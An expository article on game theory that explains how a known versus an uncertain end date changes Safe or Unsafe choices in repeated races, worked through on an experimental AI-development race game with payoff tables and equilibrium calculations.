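# How an Uncertain End Date Affects Risk-Taking in Repeated Races

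## Races, safety choices and the rule that ends the game

In a repeated race, two firms compete for the same prize over a series of rounds, and in each round each firm chooses to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work brings faster progress than safe work but raises the chance of a setback, in which a firm that took risks loses its earnings from the race. Progress accumulates, and the prize goes to whichever firm is ahead, or first, at the end. Neither firm knows when the race will end. A regulator might close it, a large customer might settle on one supplier, or the technology might start to work.

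Economists have long studied races of this kind with patents in mind. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race to develop artificial intelligence (AI). They note that the model also fits a vaccine race, or drug firms that might cut corners on clinical trials to be first to market. A firm pays a cost for every round of Safe work and none for Unsafe work, which is also faster. However, the setback becomes more likely the more often the winner has skipped precautions.

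### The terms of the game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes, measured against the players' own preferences, that perhaps none of them intended. The stage game is the choice players face in a single round, and a repeated game is a series of such rounds. A payoff is the number for what a player gets from a given combination of choices. In a race, payoffs come from the earnings of each round and the prize at the end.

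A choice is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave participants a stage game in which Unsafe is dominant. Unsafe is not necessarily the best choice over the whole race, because a choice in round 2 may change what the rival does in round 3, and the risk that builds up through Unsafe work takes effect only at the end.

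A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's choice in every round for every possible history of the race up to then. One example is Always Unsafe. Another is Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, and a repeated game can have many equilibria. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory work, reports a common complaint that the theory allows both cooperation and its opposite in equilibrium if players care enough about the future. This is one reason economists run experiments on the subject.

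### Three ways of not knowing the end

With a known end, all players know from the start which round is the last. An uncertain end can mean several things, and the difference matters because it affects what players can learn as the race goes on.

The simplest case is a random stopping time with known odds, where a chance device decides after each round whether there will be another. The stopping probability is the chance that the race ends after the current round, and the continuation probability is the chance that it goes on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) sets out the general form, in which the continuation probability can stay constant or vary from round to round. Han and colleagues use a constant probability, ω, so the average race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds, or ten rounds if ω is 0.9. Roth and Murnighan introduced the method to laboratory experiments in 1978, and Frechette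 and Yuksel (2016) describe it as the standard way to run a game without a fixed end.

Theorists often treat such a game as an endless one in which later payoffs count for less. If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, a player has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of reaching a payoff two rounds ahead. A player who cares about the average result will therefore give that payoff 64% of its full weight, the same as in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.8 per round. The two games have the same expected payoffs but can differ in their range of results, because real stopping makes some races short and others long, while an endless game doesn't vary in length.

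When the distance to the finish line is unknown, the race ends once somebody has made enough progress, but nobody knows how much is enough. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) analyses this problem for a single firm without rivals, which spends money to advance over a random distance. The firm's decisions depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance of success over the next short stretch given that it has not yet succeeded. Failure so far is encouraging if the hazard rate rises with progress, because the goal is probably close, but discouraging about the whole project if the rate falls. Grossman and Shapiro show that a firm whose hazard rate never falls will finish a project it starts and spend more as it advances, while a firm whose hazard rate declines for long enough may cut its spending or give up.

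This differs from random stopping in two ways. The firm can bring the end closer by working faster, which no player can do when the race ends at random, and its progress provides information. A rival's progress provides even more. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a two-stage race, due to Choi, in which no firm knows how likely success is in the first stage. One firm's early success therefore also helps its rival, because it is a sign that the problem is not so hard.

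A player can know exactly how much work remains in a race without knowing how many rounds it will take. This was possible in the patent races that Kassab and Xie (2025) ran in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. The races had an indefinite horizon but complete information, and the experimenters varied how far the players' starting knowledge was from the target.

A race may also stop after any round with a probability the players don't know. Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment of this type, in which teams played a repeated game without being told its length or the continuation probability, and twice switched to a new opponent. Teams could estimate the likely duration from earlier matches, and they apparently came to treat the game as finite.

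Even researchers can mistake one of these conditions for another. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in games that always ran for 15 rounds. The prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about the end. The paper's first version, however, described a hidden number of rounds between 7 and 15, with a known upper limit. It also compared the models' cooperation with the theoretical prediction for a known last round. The revised version withdraws that comparison because the models did not know which round would be last.

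The description differs from the actual test more than it may seem to. If the number of rounds had been drawn with equal probability from 7 to 15, and the models knew this, they could work out that round 7 had a one in nine chance of being the last, that round 14 had a one in two chance, and that round 15 was certain to be the last. A player who knows only that it has reached round 15 can't tell that the game is about to end.

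A player who knows the number of rounds may still be unsure what its rival knows. *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* deals with players who almost certainly know the exact number, but whose knowledge falls just short of common knowledge (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit). This small difference is enough to change which outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

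### One stopping rule, worked through

Random stopping with known odds is the case that allows exact calculation. For example, a race might be guaranteed to last five rounds, then have a 20% chance of ending after round 5 and after each later round. Fernández Domingos and Han used this rule in their experiment. An earlier study by Feinberg and Husted (1993), mentioned by Dal Bó and Fréchette, also combined guaranteed rounds with random stopping.

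The race lasts exactly seven rounds if it continues after the draws in rounds 5 and 6 and stops after the draw in round 7. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. In general, the probability that the race lasts exactly w rounds, where w is at least 5, is 0.2 × 0.8^(w − 5).

| Length in rounds | Chance of exactly this length | Chance of this length or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
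| 6 | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| 7 | 12.8% | 48.8% |
| 8 | 10.2% | 59.0% |
| 9 | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 73.8% |

The remaining 26.2% of races run for more than ten rounds.

The most likely length (the mode) is five rounds, because each further round is less likely to be the last than the one before it. Even so, four races in five go on past round 5. The median is eight rounds, because fewer than half of all races end by round 7 and more than half end by round 8.

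To find the mean, or expected, length of the game, let m be the expected number of rounds from round 5 onward, including round 5. Round 5 is certain to be played, and there is a 0.8 probability of another round after it. A player who reaches that next round faces the same situation as in round 5 and can again expect m rounds. So m = 1 + 0.8m, which gives m = 5. Adding the four earlier rounds gives an expected length of nine rounds.

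The same equation holds in every round from round 5 on, so the expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, stays at five. Before that, it falls by one each round, from nine in round 1 to six in round 4. A player in round 5 should therefore expect the race to end around round 9, but if it reaches round 12, it should expect the race to end around round 16.

Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants that the race would last ten rounds on average, rather than nine, and found the mistake only when they analysed the data. Adding the full five expected rounds to the five guaranteed ones gives ten, but this counts round 5 twice. Ten is the correct average only for races that survive the draw after round 5. They report an average of 9.56 rounds over the 173 games, which they regard as close to nine, though it is about as close to ten. Individual races vary so much in length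 that an average over 173 of them can easily differ from the true average by a third of a round or more.

### Average length and spread

That variation is separate from expected length. Under the five-round rule, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical race strays from the average, is about 4.5 rounds. A race that everybody knows will last nine rounds has the same expected length but a standard deviation of zero. The expected length is also nine if no rounds are guaranteed and the race stops with probability one in nine after every round, including the first, as in the model of Han and colleagues with ω at 8/9. The standard deviation is then about 8.5 rounds. Under this rule, 38% of races end before round 5, which cannot happen under the five-round rule, and about 9% go beyond round 20, compared with 3% under the five-round rule.

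Players may care about the spread of possible game lengths as well as the average. For a single firm, Grossman and Shapiro prove that of two projects with the same expected difficulty, the riskier one is always preferable. An important step in the proof is that each extra bit of distance to a known goal reduces the project's value to the firm by less than the bit before. The gain from a goal being closer than expected therefore outweighs the loss from its being farther by the same amount. The result does not carry over directly to a race between two firms, because their firm has no rival and its distance to the goal is not a random number of rounds. It does mean that one cannot assume that replacing a fixed length with a random one of the same average changes nothing else.

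People may also not believe the odds. *Facing the Grim Truth*, which reports an experiment on repeated games against programmed opponents, raises the possibility that participants who know the continuation probability is constant still think the end becomes more likely as the game goes on. For such a player, the end always seems to be getting closer, and the situation starts to resemble the even draw over 7 to 15.

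Past progress still matters when the stopping probability is constant. Doraszelski (2003) discusses an older family of research races in which success is equally likely at every moment, regardless of past work, so what a firm has learned so far has no bearing on what it should do now. In a repeated race, only the stopping rule is memoryless in this sense. The lead, the difference in accumulated progress between a player and its rival, carries over from round to round. A firm that is two steps behind in round 12 has the same expected five rounds left as it had in round 5, but it still has to make up the two steps, and there is a 20% chance that the current round is its last opportunity.

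Suppose two firms know their race will last nine rounds, while two others race under the five-round rule, for the same prize and with the same risk of a setback. The average length is the same for both pairs. Will the firms that do not know the last round choose Unsafe more often, less often, or about as often but at different times?

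## Why an unknown last round can support restraint

The standard answer is that they will choose it less often. This answer comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler game than a race. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Since T > R > P > S, defection is dominant, yet mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Safe corresponds to cooperation here and Unsafe to defection. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

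### How a known last round undoes cooperation

If both players know that they will play exactly nine rounds, both defect in round 9, as they would in a game played once, because neither can punish or reward the other later. In round 8, both know that they will defect in round 9 whatever happens now, so cooperating cannot earn a later reward. It also lowers a player's score by 2 points if the rival cooperates (3 rather than 5) and by 1 point if the rival defects (0 rather than 1), so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends with 9 points, when both could have had 27 by cooperating in every round.

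This argument is called backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that it leaves permanent defection as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the only one in which the players' strategies are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* gives the stronger result that every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to defection in every round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, explain why. A player can always secure P by defecting, and P is also its payoff in the single-round equilibrium, so no one can threaten it with anything worse.

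Besides a known end, the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and selfish, and to stay certain whatever happens. Even after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, each must still expect the other to defect in the next round.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that uncertainty about the rival can produce cooperation even when the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose two selfish players have cooperated for seven of nine rounds, and each thinks there is a probability p that the other plays Conditionally Safe. A player who defects in round 8 gains 2 points. But a Conditionally Safe rival will then defect in round 9, leaving the player with 1 point in that round instead of the 5 it could have had by waiting until then to defect. A selfish rival will defect in round 9 either way. The expected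 loss is therefore 4p, so a player whose p is above one half does better to wait. Earlier in the game more rounds are at stake, so a smaller p can be enough.

Cooperation can also survive a known end if the last round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that after nine rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms choose once between a shared technical standard and separate ones. Each gets 4 if both choose the shared standard, 1 if both choose separate standards, and 0 if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the firms can credibly agree to choose the shared standard if nobody has defected and separate standards otherwise. A firm that defects in round 9 then gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in the last, and one that defects earlier loses even more. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove a general result of this kind for long games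 with a fixed end.

### What the chance of another round changes

Now let the game continue after each round with a constant probability d. Both players use permanent retaliation: each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in this round, R in the next with probability d, R in the one after with probability d², and so on:

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

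A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and therefore

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs used here, d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Because d is constant, a player faces the same expected future in every round and doesn't need to work out separately whether to defect in round 6 or round 20. The threat is credible because defection is the best reply to a rival who always defects.

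| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Payoff from cooperating throughout | Payoff from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, used a laboratory game in which T was 1,000, R was 800 and P was 350, so the threshold was 200/650, or about 0.31. They therefore expected cooperation to be possible in equilibrium when the continuation probability was 5/6, but not when it was 1/6.

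In both of those games the players did not know which round would be last, so an uncertain end does not help players cooperate if the game is likely enough to stop. The continuation probability acts as a discount factor, so a higher chance of ending weakens the threat of retaliation. If players also care less about later payoffs for some other reason, the two factors multiply. A continuation probability of 0.6 is enough to support cooperation here if players are perfectly patient. It is not enough if they value each round's payoff at 80% of the previous round's, because the combined factor is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is too low.

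The condition is easier to interpret in terms of rounds. A player who defects gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if the expected number of further rounds, not counting the current one, is at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is one round with these payoffs. Milchtaich and Weiss derive this condition for the general case, in which the continuation probability may change from round to round. Under the five-round rule, players can always expect at least four further rounds, so the temptation payoff T could rise from 5 to 11 and cooperation would still hold.

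An endless game can still unravel if the continuation probability falls. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which this probability starts close to 1 and declines towards one half without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. If the temptation payoff is 4, the threshold for cooperation is 0.5, so the continuation probability always stays above it and the players can cooperate. If the temptation payoff is 5, the threshold is 0.6, and the continuation probability eventually falls below it. Both players can work out in advance when this will happen, so it has the same effect as a known last round, and the only equilibrium is defection from the start. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the distinction between finite and infinite games is less useful than asking whether the last part of a game contains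 a severe enough threat.

### A random end with a latest possible round

A game can have an uncertain end and still have a latest possible round, as with the even draw over 7 to 15 rounds. Players who reach round 15 know it is the last and defect. They also defect in round 14. The chance of another round is then one in two, which meets the threshold of 0.5 for cooperation, but that threshold assumes that cooperation would continue in the next round, and in round 15 it would not. The same reasoning applies to round 13 and each earlier round, so cooperation unravels back to round 1, even though nobody knows how long the game will last.

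Basu's *Modeling finitely-repeated games with uncertain termination* (1987) examined how to model games that are certain to end at an unspecified point. A dispute over the same question began that year, when Carroll argued in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) that cooperative equilibria do not emerge in such games. Becker and Cudd published a response, and Carroll replied. Games of this kind may or may not have a latest possible round. A game that stops with probability 0.2 after every round has none, so players can sustain cooperation, but they cannot do so when the number of rounds has a known upper limit.

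The upper limit has this effect however remote it is. If a race under the five-round rule must also stop at round 100, the chance of getting that far is less than one in a billion, yet in theory the limit is enough to remove all cooperation from round 1 onward. Real players seem very unlikely to respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to relax the theory, by assuming that players ignore very small gains. Cooperating until the last few rounds of a long game is then an approximate equilibrium, even with a known end. With the limit at round 100, the expected gain from planning to defect in that round is about a billionth of a point.

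Normann and Wallace report a related objection to experiments with random stopping, raised by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich. Participants know that an experimenter can't keep them in the laboratory forever, so the game has an upper limit whatever the instructions say, and backward induction should apply. Any real race also has an upper limit. But Bigoni, Casari and colleagues note in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015) that participants may have different beliefs about exactly when the end must come. Backward induction needs a round that both players recognise as the last possible one.

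### When players have different information about the end

Players can sustain some cooperation in a finite game even when each has some private information about its length. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies two players who each know when they will have to leave, but not when the other will. The game ends when the first of them leaves. For example, each of two firms might know when its own funding runs out, but not when the other's does.

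Each player will defect in its own last round, but it has a reason to cooperate in the round before. The rival probably has longer to go and expects cooperation to continue, so cooperating now keeps the rival cooperating for one more round, in which the player can defect at the rival's expense. In Salmi's game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the rival's by a larger amount. If the two exit dates are independent, players can cooperate until the last round provided the continuation probability is at least the player's loss divided by the rival's gain. The threshold is the same when players know nothing about their own exit dates.

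If the exit dates are likely to coincide, this simple strategy fails, because a player near its exit suspects that its rival is about to leave too. Salmi uses α for the probability that the two dates are identical. If the gain is three times the cost, the simple strategy can work only when α is below one half. Above that, each player has to start defecting with some probability as its exit approaches, so continued cooperation becomes evidence that the rival has longer to go. Salmi proves that such strategies bring average payoffs close to those of full cooperation for any α below 1, as long as the chance of stopping after each round is small enough. If α is 1, both players know the last round and cooperation unravels.

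Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* comes even closer to a known end. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin K. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to an order of ε times the number of rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 0.01, the chain of each player knowing what the other knows runs to ten steps. The number of rounds deviates from its expected value by an exponentially small amount. Neyman proves that this small uncertainty is enough to make cooperation possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The earlier version of the paper had a margin of just one round, but proved the result only for Nash equilibrium.

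These results suggest that the strict argument from a known last round is fragile. A regulator who tells two firms the closing date separately may leave them more room for restraint than one who announces it in public, where each firm can see that the other has heard. But the results concern particular patterns of information, and they don't imply that any slight doubt about the end will produce cooperation.

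### What the folk theorem leaves open

The general result behind these arguments is the folk theorem. In its usual form, it states that if the continuation probability is high enough, players can reach any feasible and individually rational average payoff in equilibrium. A payoff is feasible if some mix of the stage game's outcomes yields it, and individually rational if each player gets more than the 1 point per round it could secure here against the most hostile rival. Benoît and Krishna describe the resulting set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted".

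Mutual cooperation is one of these outcomes. Permanent defection by both firms is also an equilibrium at every continuation probability d. Some equilibria are lopsided. Suppose one firm cooperates in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both threaten permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. The first firm averages 1.5 points a round and the second 4. If d is 0.85 or more, neither gains by departing, since the exploited firm still does better than under mutual defection. A long expected future can therefore support an arrangement in which one firm takes all the risks and the other tolerates it.

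The threshold for d also doesn't reflect the loss from trusting the wrong rival, because it doesn't depend on S. Suppose a player thinks its rival will either retaliate permanently or always defect. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a player who starts by cooperating and retaliates against defection earns 6 points more than one who always defects if the rival is of the retaliating kind, and 1 point less if the rival always defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a retaliating rival is at least one in seven. At 0.6 the chance has to be at least one in two, and at 0.5 any doubt makes defection the better choice. If S were −10 instead of 0, a player at 0.8 would need to be about 65% confident that the rival retaliates, although the threshold for d would still be 0.5. So even when d is already above the threshold, a longer expected future can encourage cooperation, though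 not guarantee it, because players need less confidence in each other.

### What retaliation has to achieve

This argument requires that the players do better under mutual restraint than under mutual aggression. If P rises from 1 to 2, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and at 2.9 it is 0.95. If P is as high as R, retaliation leaves a player no worse off than mutual restraint would, so no continuation probability below 1 is enough to sustain restraint. Two firms that would both rather race unsafely than both work safely have no reason to restrain each other, however long they expect the race to last.

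Restraint also requires players to see soon enough what their rivals do. If rivals discover a defection only after k rounds, and the defector gets T in each of them, the condition for cooperation becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With a threshold of 0.5 and a continuation probability of 0.8, cooperation survives a delay of three rounds, since 0.8³ is about 0.51, but not four, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. According to Bigoni and colleagues, if players can respond almost at once, the gain from defecting is small compared with the punishment that follows, and the last-round effect is much weaker. In their game the threshold is also 0.5, so players who need a second to react require an expected duration of only two seconds. Whether a race of a few years is long enough to support restraint may therefore depend on how quickly each firm learns what the other is doing.

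Finally, retaliation has to take back at least as much as the defector gained. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every round starts with the same payoffs, and a defector keeps only the extra earnings from the rounds in which it went unpunished. In a race, the defector also keeps its progress, so a rival who responds with Unsafe may stop the lead from growing without closing it.

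## The AI race game under a known and an uncertain end

How well this progress protects a defector depends on the size of the prize, the risk of a setback and the number of rounds left. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published a two-player game with a number for each of these, so we can calculate what players gain by knowing which round is the last.

### The rules

Each player runs a company that competes with one other. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and then see each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The race follows the five-round rule, with its expected length of nine rounds. Each round also pays the players directly, in points:

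| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had already used the values behind these payoffs. The companies share 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company then loses 1 point for its precautions. An Unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one, so when they compete, the Unsafe company gets 1.5/2.5 of the 4 points, or 2.4, and the Safe company gets 1.6 minus 1, or 0.6. Two Unsafe companies get 2 points each, while two Safe companies get 1 each after the deduction.

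When the race ends, the player with more progress wins a prize of 100 points. If the two players are tied, each gets 50. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback. Its probability is the maximum private risk times the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of a setback. A setback wipes out both the prize and the player's round earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

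A player who finishes behind gets no prize but keeps its round earnings, however many risks it took. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the game for language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, noted that both companies build up risk, but only a company that wins or ties is exposed to it.

### Why one round is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the notation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the round payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe is the dominant choice, as defection is in that game. But P is greater than R, so two Unsafe players each earn twice as much per round as two Safe players. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. It poses no dilemma because the best choice for each player is also best for both, and threatening to retaliate with Unsafe does not deter a player from choosing it.

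The prize and the setback change this over the whole race. Let p be the maximum private risk, and suppose that each player decides before round 1 to be either Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Over an average of nine rounds, the expected totals are:

| Own course | Rival's course | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) |
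| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han derive three thresholds from these totals. Two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe players if 59 > 68(1 − p), so p must exceed 1 − 59/68, or 0.132. Below that level, the race as a whole is still a Deadlock. At a maximum risk of 0.1, two Unsafe players earn 61.2 points each, slightly more than the 59 that two Safe players each earn.

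Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means p must be at least 0.515. Unsafe is the best reply to an Unsafe rival if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p must be no higher than 0.921. When p is between 0.515 and 0.921, each player does best to match the other, so mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both equilibria.

The two higher risk levels in the experiment, 0.6 and 0.9, lie in this range. If companies had to choose one course for the whole race, they could sustain restraint at these levels without any threat of retaliation. A company that was always Unsafe against a Safe rival would be certain to win the race, but at a maximum risk of 0.6 it would earn only 48.6 points on average, compared with 59 if it stayed Safe.

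### When the length makes no difference

These totals are the same whether players know the race will last exactly nine rounds or only that it will last nine on average. If players make the same choice every round, each extra round adds a constant amount to their expected total. Two Safe players each get 50 points plus 1 per round, so they get 55 each in a five-round race and 63 in a 13-round race. The average is 59, the same as in a nine-round race. The chance of a setback doesn't depend on the length either, because a player who is always Unsafe has an Unsafe share of 100% in a race of any length. The length also doesn't affect who wins, because an Unsafe player leads a Safe one from the first round.

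This is also why the mistaken average of ten rounds in the instructions had little effect on these comparisons. With ten rounds, the three thresholds would be 0.143, 0.516 and 0.914.

A risk-averse player might still prefer the known length, but the difference is small compared with a prize of 100 points. Apart from risk aversion, information about the end is useful only to a player who can change strategy in response.

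### The last round of a known nine-round race

Suppose both players know that the race will last nine rounds, and both have played Safe in the first eight. Each now has 8 points and 8 steps. The totals that follow are calculated from the published rules and do not appear in the paper.

| Choices in round 9 | Expected total | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
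| Unsafe against Safe | 110.4(1 − p/9) | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 60(1 − p/9) | 59.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

Unsafe is dominant at every risk level tested, and would be even if p were 1. Choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds exposes the winner to only one-ninth of the maximum risk, but the extra half step lets the player win the whole prize instead of sharing it. At a maximum risk of 0.9, the player accepts a 10% chance of losing about 110 points, an average loss of 11 points, and gains 51.4 points if no setback occurs. A winner that chose Unsafe in every round would face a 90% chance of a setback.

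When p is 0.6 or 0.9, this last round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players would be better off if both stayed Safe. The payoffs have this order whenever p is above 0.15.

The same argument applies to round 8. After seven Safe rounds each, the players know that they will both choose Unsafe in round 9 if they are still level. If one pulls half a step ahead in round 8, both will still choose Unsafe in round 9, the trailing player hoping to draw level and the leader to prevent that. With p at 0.9, choosing Unsafe in round 8 therefore earns 89.1 points against a Safe rival, compared with 54 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 48.8, compared with 9.6. Unsafe is also dominant in round 8 at the other two risk levels.

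However, a known end does not always lead to Unsafe play from the start, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leads to defection in every round. Suppose the risk level p is 0.9 and the rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who does the same earns 6.8 points on average. A player who plays Safe in round 1 and Unsafe afterwards earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6, because they finish half a step behind and never face a setback. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to play Unsafe in every round at this risk level. It is an equilibrium when p is 0.1 or 0.6, because winning or sharing the prize is then worth more than the safety of second place.

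So the known end rules out mutual restraint in all nine rounds at every risk level, but what replaces it depends on the risk.

### Four strategies for an uncertain end

Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies for the race with an uncertain end: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe. The last starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous choice.

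They calculated the expected totals directly for pairs of unconditional strategies and estimated the rest from 10,000 simulated races per pair. The next table gives exact values, again calculated from the published rules, for p = 0.6 and, after the slash, for p = 0.9.

| Own strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe | Against Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
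|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 59 / 59 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| Conditionally Safe | 59 / 59 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 59 / 59 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 101.8 / 97.4 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

A strategy is in equilibrium with itself if no other row has a higher number in its column. The paper finds that Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe both meet this condition at maximum risks of 0.1 and 0.6. The two strategies play identically against each other and against themselves, because both players start Unsafe and neither ever sees a Safe choice to copy. At 0.9, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium.

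Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe rival plays Unsafe once, sees that its opponent is Safe, and plays Safe from then on. It wins every race by half a step, with very little risk. Always Safe was an equilibrium when players could choose only between two fixed courses, but it stops being one when they can use strategies that respond to the rival.

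When the setback probability is 0.9, Conditionally Safe does well partly because it loses races. Against Always Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in round 1, copies the rival for the rest of the race and never catches up. It earns 16.6 points, while the winner earns 11.8 on average because of the setback risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also explain this equilibrium by noting that deliberately staying behind is safer than winning. The equilibrium therefore depends on both the threat of retaliation and the rule that losers face no setback.

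The same four strategies in a race of exactly nine rounds have the same equilibria at all three risk levels. However, this comparison can't detect the last-round effect, because none of the strategies takes the round number into account, so none can switch to Unsafe in round 9. A known end could therefore still be harmful.

### Odd and even lengths

The length of the race can decide who wins even when the players ignore the round number. When Conditionally Antisocial Safe meets Conditionally Safe, the first plays Unsafe in round 1 and the second plays Safe. Each then copies the other's previous move, so they swap roles every round. The player who started Unsafe is half a step ahead after every odd round, and the two are level after every even round.

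In a race of nine rounds, the player that started Unsafe plays Unsafe in five rounds and wins. It earns 14.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize. With a maximum risk of 0.6, it has a one-in-three chance of a setback, so its expected total is 76.3 points. In a race of ten rounds, both players play Unsafe in five rounds and share the prize. Each has 65 points and a 30% chance of losing them, so each player's expected total is 45.5.

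| Race, with p = 0.6 | Starting Unsafe, then copying | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds, known | 76.3 | 59 |
| Ten rounds, known | 45.5 | 60 |
| Uncertain end, nine on average | 61.6 | 59 |

These are again calculations from the published rules. In the races of known length, the player who starts Unsafe keeps to its copying rule, even though it would do better by playing Unsafe only in the last round.

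Starting Unsafe can gain 17.3 points over mutual restraint, but one extra round turns that gain into a loss of 14.5. Under the uncertain end, five races in nine have an odd length because round 5 is the first at which the race can stop. This small bias makes starting Unsafe 2.6 points better than restraint, so Conditionally Safe is not an equilibrium at 0.6. In a race of exactly ten rounds, both Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe would be equilibria.

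The uncertain end averages over lucky and unlucky race lengths, so a player can't plan to finish on an odd round. The result also shows that a comparison between a fixed and a random length can be very sensitive to the fixed length chosen, because half a step decides a prize of 100 points. An experimenter who compared a known ten-round race with an uncertain one could find a difference that came mostly from ten being even.

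### The evolutionary model

An equilibrium does not tell us which strategies players will come to use. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also model a population whose members play the race against each other and sometimes switch strategy. A member compares its average payoff with that of another member and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f₁ − f₂)))

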